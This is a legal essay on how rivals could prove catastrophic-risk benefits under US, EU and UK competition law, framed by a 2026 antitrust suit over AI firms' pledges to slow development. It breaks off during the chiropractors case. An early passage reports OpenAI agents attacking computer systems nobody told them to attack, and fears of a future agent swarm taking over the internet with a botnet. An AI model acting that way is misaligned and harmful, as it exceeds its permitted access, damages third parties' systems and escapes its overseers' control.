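# Proving catastrophic risk in competition cases: the rule of reason, effects-based analysis and contested estimates of AI danger

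## What is a competition court asked to decide when rivals say their agreement prevents a catastrophe?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rival firms to agree on matters that competition is supposed to decide, such as prices, output or release dates. Firms can sometimes save an agreement by showing that it does more good than harm, but the burden of proof is on them. The benefit is usually something ordinary, like cheaper delivery or a shared plug design. It is much harder to show when the rivals say that their agreement lowers the chance of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. A lawsuit over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI), which began in California in September 2026, is a concrete example.

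### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called on his industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The incident, named after Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did little damage. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of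 dollars of damage.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The second step is the one that concerns competition lawyers. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

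The other three heads replied within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote an hour after the essay appeared that "Dario is right". At half past twelve, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of the replies contains a date, a speed limit or the name of a model to hold back, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four men agreed on what "slow" means.

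Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The alleged agreement took shape largely in public on 12 September, and the complaint is built from the companies' own public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs allege that they are injured because a subscription will buy less. They say consumers lose if the chief rivals in AI agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

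According to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), the plaintiffs complain that the four companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to one company slowing down alone. They also cite an acknowledgement, in a July statement, of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. To the plaintiffs, this is evidence that competition was working and that the companies wanted relief from it. The companies could cite the same pressure to explain why no single firm could fix the problem.

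The plaintiffs' lawyers do not deny the danger either, at least when they talk to reporters. Nick Rowley, who leads them, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. His remark is not a concession in court, but it suggests that the parties may disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether this agreement makes it any safer, and who should decide.

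The four companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. It is unclear whether they have since answered the complaint in court or asked the judge to dismiss it, or whether the judge has ruled on anything.

The rivals' obvious first defence is that they made no agreement, which they can argue without proving any risk of catastrophe. US law punishes rivals for agreeing, but not for reaching the same view separately. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) the Supreme Court looked for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) it held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, since rivals often behave alike for reasons of their own. If four chief executives praise the same essay on the same day, they might have made an agreement in public, or they might only have expressed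 an opinion.

Anthropic's later conduct fits the second description better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation and described the company's own steps as "voluntary and unilateral". Whatever his reasons, he was describing the two routes that carry the least antitrust risk, acting because a statute requires it and acting alone. But a court could accept everything in the essay and still find that the companies had made an agreement in September. The rest of the analysis matters only if a court finds an agreement, in this case or in a later one with a signed document.

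### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A restraint is a term in an agreement that limits how the parties compete. Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the statute to ban only unreasonable restraints. Judges have two main ways to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

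Suppose two bakeries on the same street both sell bread through the night. The owners are tired of it, so they agree to close from ten in the evening until five in the morning.

Under the per se rule, the bakers lose as soon as a plaintiff proves that they made the agreement (and, in a private suit, that it harmed the plaintiff). The court does not let them explain why they made it. Judges apply this rule only to a short list of restraints, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output, and an agreement to sell no bread for seven hours a day looks a lot like a limit on output. Courts justify the rule's severity by a judgement about probability. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts condemn these practices outright "because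 the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The rule also condemns a few harmless agreements, which the courts accept in order to keep it simple.

The football case also shows how an agreement can avoid the per se rule. The colleges had limited output, but the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason.

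That other method is the rule of reason, under which the court looks at what the agreement has done or is likely to do. If a supermarket around the corner sells bread all night, the customers may have lost nothing. If they have lost something, the bakers may offer a procompetitive justification, meaning a benefit to competition or to consumers that excuses the restraint. They might say that closing at night lets them share one delivery van at dawn, which has made bread cheaper. The plaintiff can reply that they could share the van and still stay open at night. Lawyers call that a less restrictive alternative, and a justification usually fails if one exists. The rule of reason also sets what each side has to prove and in what order.

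European law raises similar questions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that may affect trade between member states and that have as their object or effect the restriction of competition. Four global AI companies are large enough for it to apply, though two bakeries on one street almost certainly would not be. Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without concluding an agreement, so the European Commission might need less than a US plaintiff would to build a case from four public statements.

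In Europe too, the authority need not prove any effects when the object of an agreement is to restrict competition. But the parties can still try to justify such an agreement, which they cannot do under the per se rule. Article 101(3) exempts any restrictive agreement, in principle even a cartel, if the parties prove that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary, and that enough competition remains. The United Kingdom has kept nearly the same prohibition and exemption in its Competition Act 1998. Effects-based analysis is the general name for any method of judging conduct by its likely consequences rather than its form, and the rule of reason is the American version.

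Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk who wrote three months before the lawsuit, thinks the method an American court would apply to a slowdown among AI companies depends on the slowdown's design. Felstead works from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other developers are told and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little for section 1 to prohibit. If all of them sign a contract to stop, a court may see a plain limit on output and apply the per se rule. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor falls in between, because one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market.

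A pause works only if the companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an agreement. The statements of 12 September have none of them. They are therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy, but they would also be weak evidence of a benefit, since a promise that nobody can verify may not slow anything down.

### Burden and standard of proof

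Suppose the bakers escape the per se rule and offer a different excuse. They say night baking might burn down the street because their ovens run hot and their shops share an old timber building.

Someone has to prove that, and two duties are involved. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider the point at all; a letter from a fire inspector might do. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convinced the court has to be. In civil cases English judges speak of the balance of probabilities and American judges of a preponderance of the evidence, and both mean that a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. (The US government can also prosecute cartels as crimes, and then it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.)

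Suppose the chance of a fire is 1 in 200 a year when the bakers' ovens run all night and 1 in 1,000 when they do not. A court could well find it more likely than not that closing at night reduces the chance by that much. This is a claim about risk reduction, which is how much a measure lowers the probability of a harm. The bakers would lose if they instead had to show that the street will more likely than not burn, because a fire is very unlikely either way.

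If a fire would cost $10 million, the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is $50,000 a year with night baking and $10,000 without. Closing at night therefore prevents $40,000 of expected harm a year. If customers lose $25,000 a year from having no bread at night, the agreement does more good than harm. If the true reduction in risk is half the inspector's estimate, closing prevents only $20,000 of expected harm a year, and the agreement does more harm than good. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of a fire. To settle it, the bakers would call as a witness an insurer who has seen many bakery fires.

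### Why a catastrophe is harder to prove

A US court might refuse to consider the fire risk at all, before doing any of this arithmetic. The agreement protects the neighbours, most of whom do not buy bread at three in the morning, and in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a merger case, the Supreme Court refused to let benefits in one market excuse a loss of competition in another. How far that principle applies under the rule of reason is unsettled, and the Court did not decide the question in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) because the parties had not argued it. Felstead doubts that safety would count, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition endangered the public.

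AI companies could reply that preventing a catastrophe benefits their subscribers too, and that a model that stays under control is arguably a better product. Felstead also suggests that a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But the fact that the risks fall largely on outsiders is also a reason to exclude the benefit. A court that excludes it does not need to consider the probability of disaster. If a court counts it, the companies have to prove it, and they would be in a much worse position to do so than the bakers.

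The rivals would have to prove something about an event that is, on most estimates, unlikely. The claims made so far are still loose. Amodei, for example, writes in his essay that he believes an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. A claim about risk reduction is the right kind, but this one gives no figure for the risk before or after, and it depends on what the companies do with the time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust may deter AI companies from working together on safety even when the cooperation is "demonstrably beneficial", but the benefit of a slowdown is hard to demonstrate.

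The harm would also be immense. If about eight billion people would die, cutting the probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which outweighs any loss to subscribers from slower chatbots. It is hard to believe that a court should approve a cartel because of a one-in-a-million reduction that nobody can measure. Yet if the true figure is one in a hundred, rejecting the agreement for weak evidence would be a terrible mistake that no later award of damages could repair.

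Amodei fears that a botnet could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and a court could check by September 2027 whether that had happened. Human extinction can't be tested this way, because there are no past cases to count and no court would exist after the first. The companies would have to rely on near misses, such as the Hugging Face incident, and on experts, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a fraction of one percent to above ten percent.

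## Who has to prove what, and how firmly?

Expert estimates of AI danger are so far apart that a judge could hear all the evidence and still not know whom to believe. The party with the burden of persuasion would then lose. American law divides that burden between the two sides, issue by issue. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, once the other side has shown that the firms' agreement restricts competition, the firms have to prove nearly everything else.

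### Harm to competition

The usual American account of the rule of reason comes from the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did, and its contracts stopped shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The federal government and several states sued. The Court used a three-step test that both sides accepted. First, the plaintiff has to prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market (roughly, the products that buyers would accept as substitutes for one another). If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant has to show a procompetitive justification for the restraint. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff has to prove that a less restrictive alternative could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

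Step one is a burden of persuasion. A plaintiff can meet it directly, by proving that prices rose or that output or quality fell, or indirectly, by proving that the defendant has market power and adding some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The governments relied on direct evidence that American Express had raised its cut of each purchase by an average of 0.09% between 2005 and 2010 and had not spent all of the increase on rewards for cardholders. They won a seven-week trial on that evidence but lost in the Supreme Court. The Court held that a card network sells a single product, the transaction, to the shop and the cardholder together, and that the governments had not shown that the price of the whole transaction was above the competitive level. Card transactions had meanwhile grown by 30% in five years.

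Most plaintiffs fail at this step. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, has tracked how American courts decided rule-of-reason cases between 1977 and 2021. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, an essay that Carrier wrote with Mark Lemley of Stanford, put the number that ended because the plaintiff could not show an anticompetitive effect at 809 out of 897, or 90%. (They also give a figure of 97%, but that one goes back to a study Carrier published in 2009.)

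The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* would have a problem like the one in *American Express*. AI models will probably keep improving even if the companies have slowed down, so the subscribers would have to prove that they would otherwise have had better models sooner. But they are suing in California, where federal district courts must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which has made step one somewhat easier. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), Epic, the maker of the game Fortnite, challenged Apple's rule that iPhone users can get apps only through the App Store, where Apple's headline commission was 30%. The Ninth Circuit rejected Apple's objections that output had not fallen and that Apple had never raised its commission. It upheld the trial judge's findings that Apple's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years and that competition could bring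 commissions down. When Epic opened a rival store for PC games, the Steam store had cut its commission from 30% to 20%.

The 90% figure probably also overstates the subscribers' difficulty, because it covers agreements of every kind, and courts require less proof from a plaintiff when the parties to the agreement are rivals. The Supreme Court noted in *American Express* that plaintiffs need not define the market precisely when competitors have agreed not to compete. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours stronger enforcement, would go further. It told the US antitrust agencies in May that when rivals fix a price or divide a market as part of a larger joint project, the plaintiff should not have to prove any effect, and the burden should pass immediately to the rivals. If a court treated an agreed delay in releasing AI models the same way, the case would begin at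 step two.

### The justification

At step two, the Ninth Circuit requires the defendant to offer a justification that is not a pretext and that describes a form of competition on the merits, such as greater efficiency or a product that appeals more to consumers. Apple argued that its control over apps made iPhones safer and more private. Epic replied that security and privacy were social benefits with no place in antitrust law. The court rejected Epic's argument, partly because Epic had raised it too late and had earlier agreed that consumer appeal counts.

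AI companies would certainly cite that ruling. But Apple used security to distinguish its phones from its rivals', and an agreement that everyone slows down wouldn't distinguish any company from the others. The companies' argument looks more like the one the engineers made in 1978, which failed.

American courts have not settled whether the defendant must persuade the judge that the benefit exists (a burden of proof) or only produce some evidence of it (a burden of production). The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief, Ohio v. American Express*, filed in 2018, said the case law was unclear about what satisfies either party's burden at any of the three steps. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that a monopolist may "proffer" a justification, which the plaintiff must then rebut. That sounds like a burden of production. The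 American Antitrust Institute argues that it is a burden of proof, and objects that some defendants now claim to have met it by merely naming a benefit. It says the trial judge in *Epic* made a related mistake by expecting Epic to show that Apple's security rationale was a pretext, when Apple should have had to show that it was genuine.

Whether the companies have a burden of production or a burden of persuasion could decide a case about a slowdown. Suppose their expert testifies that a six-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe because safety researchers will use the time well. The plaintiffs' expert testifies that it does nothing because developers outside the agreement will catch up, and the judge finds the two equally convincing. The companies lose if they had the burden of persuasion, but if they had only a burden of production, their justification survives and the plaintiffs have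 to win at a later step.

Even a party that bears only a burden of production must support its claims with evidence. Microsoft claimed that its limits on what computer makers could change in Windows kept the system stable and consistent. The judges found that Microsoft had never substantiated this claim. Its only evidence was a document that its own staff had written. An AI developer that relied on its chief executive's essays about the danger of AI might also fail to meet the burden.

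A defendant can also prove only part of the benefit it claims. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged limits on what colleges could give them, set by the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most American college sport. The association said that fans like college sport because the players are amateurs. According to *Alston, Antitrust, and College Athletics* (2021), the association never defined amateurism very well or established the link to what fans want. The trial judge accepted only that a ban on unlimited pay might help to keep college sport distinct from the professional kind. The weak proof did not make the association lose at step two, but, as the Ninth Circuit later explained, it made step three easier for the athletes, who had a vaguer and smaller benefit to match. Likewise, the trial judge in *Epic* accepted that Apple deserved some payment for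 its intellectual property but not that it deserved 30%, so Epic needed only an alternative that would give Apple some payment.

If companies defending a coordinated slowdown can prove only that it reduces catastrophic risk by some unknown amount, the plaintiffs may need only to point to a milder measure that also reduces it by some amount. The access that Anthropic has already promised to outside evaluators could be enough.

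### The less restrictive alternative

The plaintiff bears the burden of persuasion at step three, and in American courts it cannot win merely by identifying a slightly less restrictive alternative. In *Alston* the Supreme Court said that firms need not use the least restrictive means of reaching a legitimate goal. It nevertheless upheld a partial victory for the athletes, who had shown that the NCAA could keep the benefit of its rules while substantially loosening those on education-related payments. Carrier and Lemley find these two positions impossible to reconcile, since the only restraint without a less restrictive alternative is the least restrictive one. The word "substantially" may reconcile them. The Ninth Circuit requires the alternative to be substantially less restrictive, virtually as effective, and not significantly more expensive.

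Epic failed this test. It proposed that Apple scan each app and certify it as safe, as it does for Macs, without controlling where users get it. Carrier and Lemley point out that the trial judge seemed to approve of the idea in her findings of fact but then rejected it in her legal analysis because it left out human review, which provides most of the protection against fraud.

Uncertainty about AI risk would count against the plaintiffs here, rather than against the companies as it does at step two. Suppose a court accepts that a slowdown brings a definite and large reduction in risk. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that outside audits, or a pause by one company at a time, would reduce risk by almost as much. Nobody can measure either reduction, so the plaintiffs would probably fail. The companies are therefore in the best position when they have proved their own benefit well enough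 to get past step two, but nobody can prove how it compares with that of any alternative.

### Balancing, if the court does any

*American Express* and *Alston* do not make clear who wins when the plaintiff has proved a harm, the defendant has proved a benefit, and no good alternative exists.

The two bakers show why this is a problem. Closing at night costs their customers $25,000 a year and avoids either $40,000 or $20,000 of expected fire damage, depending on which estimate is right. If a court is willing to count that benefit and the test ends after three steps, the bakers win on either estimate, and they would still win if the benefit were $20. Carrier and Lemley make the same point with a restraint that does $4 billion of harm and is the only way to get a benefit worth $100,000. They argue for a fourth step, in which the court weighs the harm against the benefit, and they call the current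 state of the law "frankly, a mess".

They have a good case on the precedents. The parties in *American Express* had agreed on the three-step version, and the plaintiffs lost at step one, so the outcome did not depend on what comes after step three. The three authorities the Court cited for its test all include some form of balancing. The appeals courts have since split into three groups. Some balance after looking for alternatives, some follow *Microsoft* and balance without a separate search for alternatives, and some look for alternatives and stop there. The Ninth Circuit is in the first group. In *Epic*, it observed that the Supreme Court's decisions neither require nor rule out a fourth step, and held that a trial court must take that step when the plaintiff fails at step three.

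However, the court hardly carried out the fourth step itself. The trial judge had not formally balanced harms against benefits, but the court excused her because she had looked at the evidence and said that the benefits offset the harms. It expected balancing to do little more than confirm the result of step three. One of the three judges, Sidney Thomas, wanted to send the case back. The Utah Attorney General (2023), with 34 other states, also objected in a brief supporting Epic's request for a rehearing, but the court refused the request. The American Antitrust Institute, in *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space*, welcomed the fourth step but thought the court had treated it as a formality.

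American courts very rarely balance benefits against harms. Carrier found balancing in 20 of 495 cases between 1977 and early 1999, in 5 of 222 over the next ten years, and in 1 of 180 between 2009 and early 2021. The total is 26 of 897, or about 3%. Another 809 ended at step one, so courts must have decided the remaining 62 (7%) at step two or three or in some other way. A company defending a slowdown would therefore have few precedents showing how an American judge weighs a benefit against a harm, and I know of none in which the benefit was a lower chance of disaster.

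*Microsoft* contains one example of weighing. Microsoft had barred computer makers from setting up a different interface that would start automatically and hide the Windows desktop. The judges called such a change a drastic alteration of Microsoft's copyrighted work and held, without giving figures, that preventing it outweighed a marginal harm to competition. They also put the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff, who must show that the harm outweighs the benefit, so the defendant wins if the two are equal.

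Some lawyers think courts should not weigh harms against benefits. A group of Former Federal Antitrust Enforcers (2022) told the Ninth Circuit that this fourth step contradicted binding precedent, and that the weighing the federal government had proposed was unworkable in Apple's case. Carrier and Lemley reply that the parties already spend tens of millions of dollars on expert witnesses, and that courts then ignore most of the evidence. But they concede that balancing gets harder when the two sides' effects fall in different markets, or when one effect is current and the other is a prediction. An AI slowdown has both problems. Skipping the balancing would also be hard to defend there, because whether the slowdown is justified depends almost entirely on how much it reduces risk.

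### The European exemption

Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law for competition cases, requires whoever alleges an infringement to prove it. It requires firms that want the Article 101(3) exemption to prove that they qualify. They must establish all four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
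- The restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
- The agreement does not let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The third condition is much like step three of the American test, except that the defendants bear the burden of proof. AI companies would have to prove that outside audits or separate pauses could not achieve the same goal. EU law also clearly requires weighing benefits against harm. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, requires appreciable objective advantages that compensate for the harm to competition, and advantages to the firms themselves are not enough.

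Suppose two equally credible experts value the bakers' fire precaution at $40,000 and $20,000, against the customers' loss of $25,000. An American court that follows *Microsoft* would let the agreement stand, because the plaintiff has not shown that the harm is greater. Under Article 101(3) the bakers would lose. (A judge could also split the difference at $30,000, and then the burden would not matter.)

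The Court of Justice requires "convincing arguments and evidence" but sets no numerical threshold. Regulation 1/2003 leaves the standard of proof in national courts largely to national law, so a German judge, who has to be convinced that a fact is true, may demand more than an Irish judge, who asks whether it is more likely than not. Under the European Commission's 2004 guidelines, firms should explain what the benefit is, how the agreement produces it, how likely and how large it is, and when it will arrive. Amodei identifies a benefit when he claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he hints at how an agreement would produce it.

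*GlaxoSmithKline v Commission* (C-501/06 P, 2009) is the most helpful European precedent for such companies, because the benefit in that case was also in the future. In 1998 Glaxo began to charge Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they exported than for medicines they sold in Spain. It argued that cheap exports to countries such as Britain cut its revenue, and that with more revenue it would do more research and develop better drugs. It could not point to a particular drug that patients would otherwise have missed. The Commission refused to exempt the pricing agreement. A lower EU court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not properly examined Glaxo's evidence. The Court of Justice upheld that part of the judgment, even though it found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition.

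The Court accepted that deciding on an exemption may require predicting an agreement's effects. The Commission needed only to be convinced that an appreciable objective advantage was "sufficiently likely", and it could assess this by asking whether the agreement was more likely than not to make such an advantage possible. If the firms' evidence is strong enough to call for an answer and the other side gives none, the firms may have met their burden of proof.

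Glaxo did not have to prove that a particular new drug would exist. By analogy, AI companies that agreed to a slowdown would have to prove only that their agreement is sufficiently likely to reduce the risk, just as the bakers need not prove that the street will burn. This extends the judgment, however. Unlike AI catastrophes, research budgets and drug discoveries have a long statistical history, and the advantage of a slowdown would be that something does not happen, while Glaxo's was something new. Even under the "sufficiently likely" standard, the companies would still have to show that the advantage is large enough to compensate for the harm.

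The Court gave its ruling under a system, ended in 2004, in which firms asked the Commission for exemptions in advance, but it still uses the language of probability. In *European Superleague* (C-333/21, 2023), about the power of football's governing bodies FIFA and UEFA to block a breakaway competition, the Court held that firms must show efficiency gains, and a fair share of them for users, with a sufficient degree of probability. It again required convincing arguments and evidence. In some earlier cases the Court had let professional and sporting bodies restrict competition for a legitimate public-interest aim without meeting the four conditions. In *European Superleague*, the Court ruled this out for agreements with an anticompetitive object. If a court puts a slowdown in that category, as it might with a plain agreement to delay products, the companies could rely only on Article 101(3).

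### The British version

The Competition Act 1998 also puts the burden of proving an exemption on the firms. The leading case on how firmly they must prove it is *Sainsbury's v Visa and Mastercard*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 under the EU rules that then applied. Supermarkets had challenged the fee that a shop's bank pays to a cardholder's bank on each purchase. Visa and Mastercard argued that the fees encouraged banks to promote cards, which also benefited shops. They complained that the Court of Appeal had demanded more proof than civil courts normally do.

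The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the standard was the ordinary balance of probabilities, but that the card companies needed cogent empirical evidence to meet it on a question like this. An economic theory of how the fees might help shops was not enough without facts about what banks had done with the money. The Court also held that the shops, as the consumers in the affected market, had to receive a fair share of the benefits, so the card companies could not rely on benefits to cardholders to offset the harm to shops.

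The party with the burden of proof lost in both *American Express* and the London case, on rather similar facts about card fees, although the restraints were different. In *American Express* the governments had to prove harm to shops and cardholders taken together, while in London the card companies had to prove a benefit to the shops alone.

The demand for empirical evidence may be harder for AI companies to meet than the balance of probabilities. They might well persuade a judge that a pause is more likely than not to reduce the risk a little, but they have no record of past catastrophes or pauses to offer as evidence. British courts must generally stay consistent with EU competition rulings from before 2021, so the companies could still rely on *GlaxoSmithKline*. *European Superleague* came later and does not bind British courts.

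| | United States: rule of reason | European Union: Article 101 | United Kingdom: Competition Act 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to competition | Plaintiff must persuade | Authority or claimant must persuade, but need not prove effects if the object is anticompetitive | As in the EU |
| Benefit | Defendant must at least produce evidence; whether it must persuade is disputed | Firms must persuade | Firms must persuade |
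| Less restrictive alternative | Plaintiff must persuade that one exists | Firms must persuade that the restriction is indispensable | As in the EU |
| Weighing benefit against harm | Plaintiff must persuade, in courts that weigh at all | Firms must persuade that the benefit compensates | As in the EU |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance of the evidence | Convincing arguments and evidence; a future benefit must be sufficiently likely; national rules apply in national courts | Balance of probabilities, with cogent empirical evidence |
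| Typical evidence | Prices, output and profit margins; internal documents; economists' testimony | Economic studies; cost and investment data; an account of how and when the benefit will arise | Market data; records of what firms did with the money; economists under cross-examination |

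## What have courts demanded when rivals pleaded safety?

Engineers, dentists and doctors have defended agreements between competitors in American courts by pointing to a danger, as the two bakers would, and a maker of nail guns made a similar argument in Europe. They all lost. A defendant with better evidence could win with the same argument if they lost only because their evidence was poor, but not if they lost because judges refuse to weigh safety against competition.

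### The engineers' ban on bidding

The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). About 12,000 of the Society's 69,000 members were consulting engineers, who design bridges, factories and airports for clients. The Society's code of ethics forbade them to quote prices that a client could compare before choosing an engineer. Clients had to choose by background and reputation and could discuss the fee only afterwards. A client who couldn't agree on a fee with one engineer could turn to another. An engineer had to withdraw if the client insisted on competing bids.

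The Society argued that bidding was dangerous. In its view, designing a sound and economical structure takes a lot of testing and calculation, and specifying something wasteful is cheaper for the engineer, so engineers who have to underbid each other will skimp on design. It also argued that clients will usually hire the lowest bidder, regardless of ability, and that some of the resulting designs will be unsafe.

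This argument had some merit. Engineers' fees made up about 5% of construction costs, but their work determined at least half of those costs, so a client who saved on the fee could easily lose more on the building. The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products.

The two sides compiled an enormous trial record, but the trial judge made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to bad engineering that hurt anyone, because he thought the ban was unlawful either way. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have looked into it, and held that he was right not to. All eight participating justices agreed that the ban was illegal, and five joined the part of the opinion that explains why the safety claim made no difference.

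Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in that opinion that the rule of reason, despite its name, does not admit every reasonable argument. A court asks only whether an agreement promotes competition or suppresses it. The Society's ban could make structures safer only by keeping fees from falling, so a more convincing safety argument also showed more clearly that the ban restrained competition.

Stevens also thought that the Society should have taken its argument to Congress, which had decided in the Sherman Act that competition produces better goods and services. He counted safety among the improvements. There might be exceptions, but judges could not look for them. Badly made cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all do serious harm, and excusing agreements among the makers of dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Only Congress could exempt an industry, and it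 had already granted some exemptions, for example to farm cooperatives and insurers.

The ruling left individuals free to act on the same worry. A client could ignore price, and an engineer could refuse to quote one before understanding the project. The Society relied heavily on a law in which Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society preferred. The Court replied that one buyer's decision not to shop on price doesn't allow sellers to impose that decision on every other buyer.

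### The dentists' refusal to send X-rays

In the 1970s, American dental insurers began to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists to send X-rays with their claims so they could check what was adequate. Many Indiana dentists refused, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The state's main dental association, which included about 85% of Indiana dentists, had persuaded many of them to sign a pledge not to send X-rays. When the association began to worry about antitrust liability, fewer than 100 dentists set up the Federation to continue the refusal. They called it a union, hoping this would exempt it from the antitrust laws, and adopted a "work rule" against sending X-rays.

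The Federation was small, but nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson belonged to it, as did about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers in those places had to send someone to the dentist's office, examine the patient separately or give up checking.

The dentists said they were protecting patients. They argued that an X-ray is not enough for a diagnosis, so an insurer that relied on one might refuse to pay for treatment the patient needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, found that the Federation had not proved this claim. The evidence on both sides was almost entirely expert opinion. The Federation's experts testified that X-rays alone are generally an insufficient basis for diagnosis, while the FTC's experts testified that X-rays are useful for assessing many complaints. The Federation identified no patient whom an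 insurer's decision had harmed and no decision that was medically wrong.

If the danger was real, the Federation should have had little trouble finding examples. Dentists in other states sent X-rays when insurers asked for them, so many patients there had insurers who used X-rays in just the way the Federation feared. As a safeguard, the insurers' clerks could pass on a doubtful claim but not refuse it, and only licensed dentists recommended paying less. The Court saw little reason to assume that the patient's own dentist was always right when the two dentists disagreed.

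A federal appeals court had sided with the dentists. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, calling their argument flawed "both legally and factually". The dentists repeated the engineers' legal mistake by claiming that customers who get the information they want will make dangerous choices. They also lacked evidence, and the Court wrote that they would lose for that reason even if concern for patients "could under some circumstances" justify such a restraint. The Court left open whether such circumstances exist.

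The decision is a poor guide to how much evidence would have been enough, because the justices did not weigh the expert testimony themselves. They had to accept the FTC's findings if a reasonable mind could have reached them on the evidence. The findings easily met that standard because so little evidence supported the dentists.

### The doctors' boycott of chiropractors

The fullest statement of what a safety plea must contain comes from a long dispute between American doctors and chiropractors. The American Medical Association (AMA), to which nearly half the country's doctors belonged, had an ethical rule, Principle 3, against associating professionally with unscientific practitioners. In 1963 it set up a Committee on Quackery, which described its mission as "the containment of chiropractic and ultimately, the elimination of chiropractic". In 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an unscientific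 cult, which brought chiropractors under Principle 3.

It was now unethical for a doctor to refer a patient to a chiropractor, accept a referral from one or teach at a chiropractic college. Hospitals kept chiropractors out too, because their accrediting body warned that they might otherwise lose accreditation. Several chiropractors sued in 1976. The parties spent much of the eight-week first trial arguing about whether chiropractic was quackery. The jury found for the doctors.

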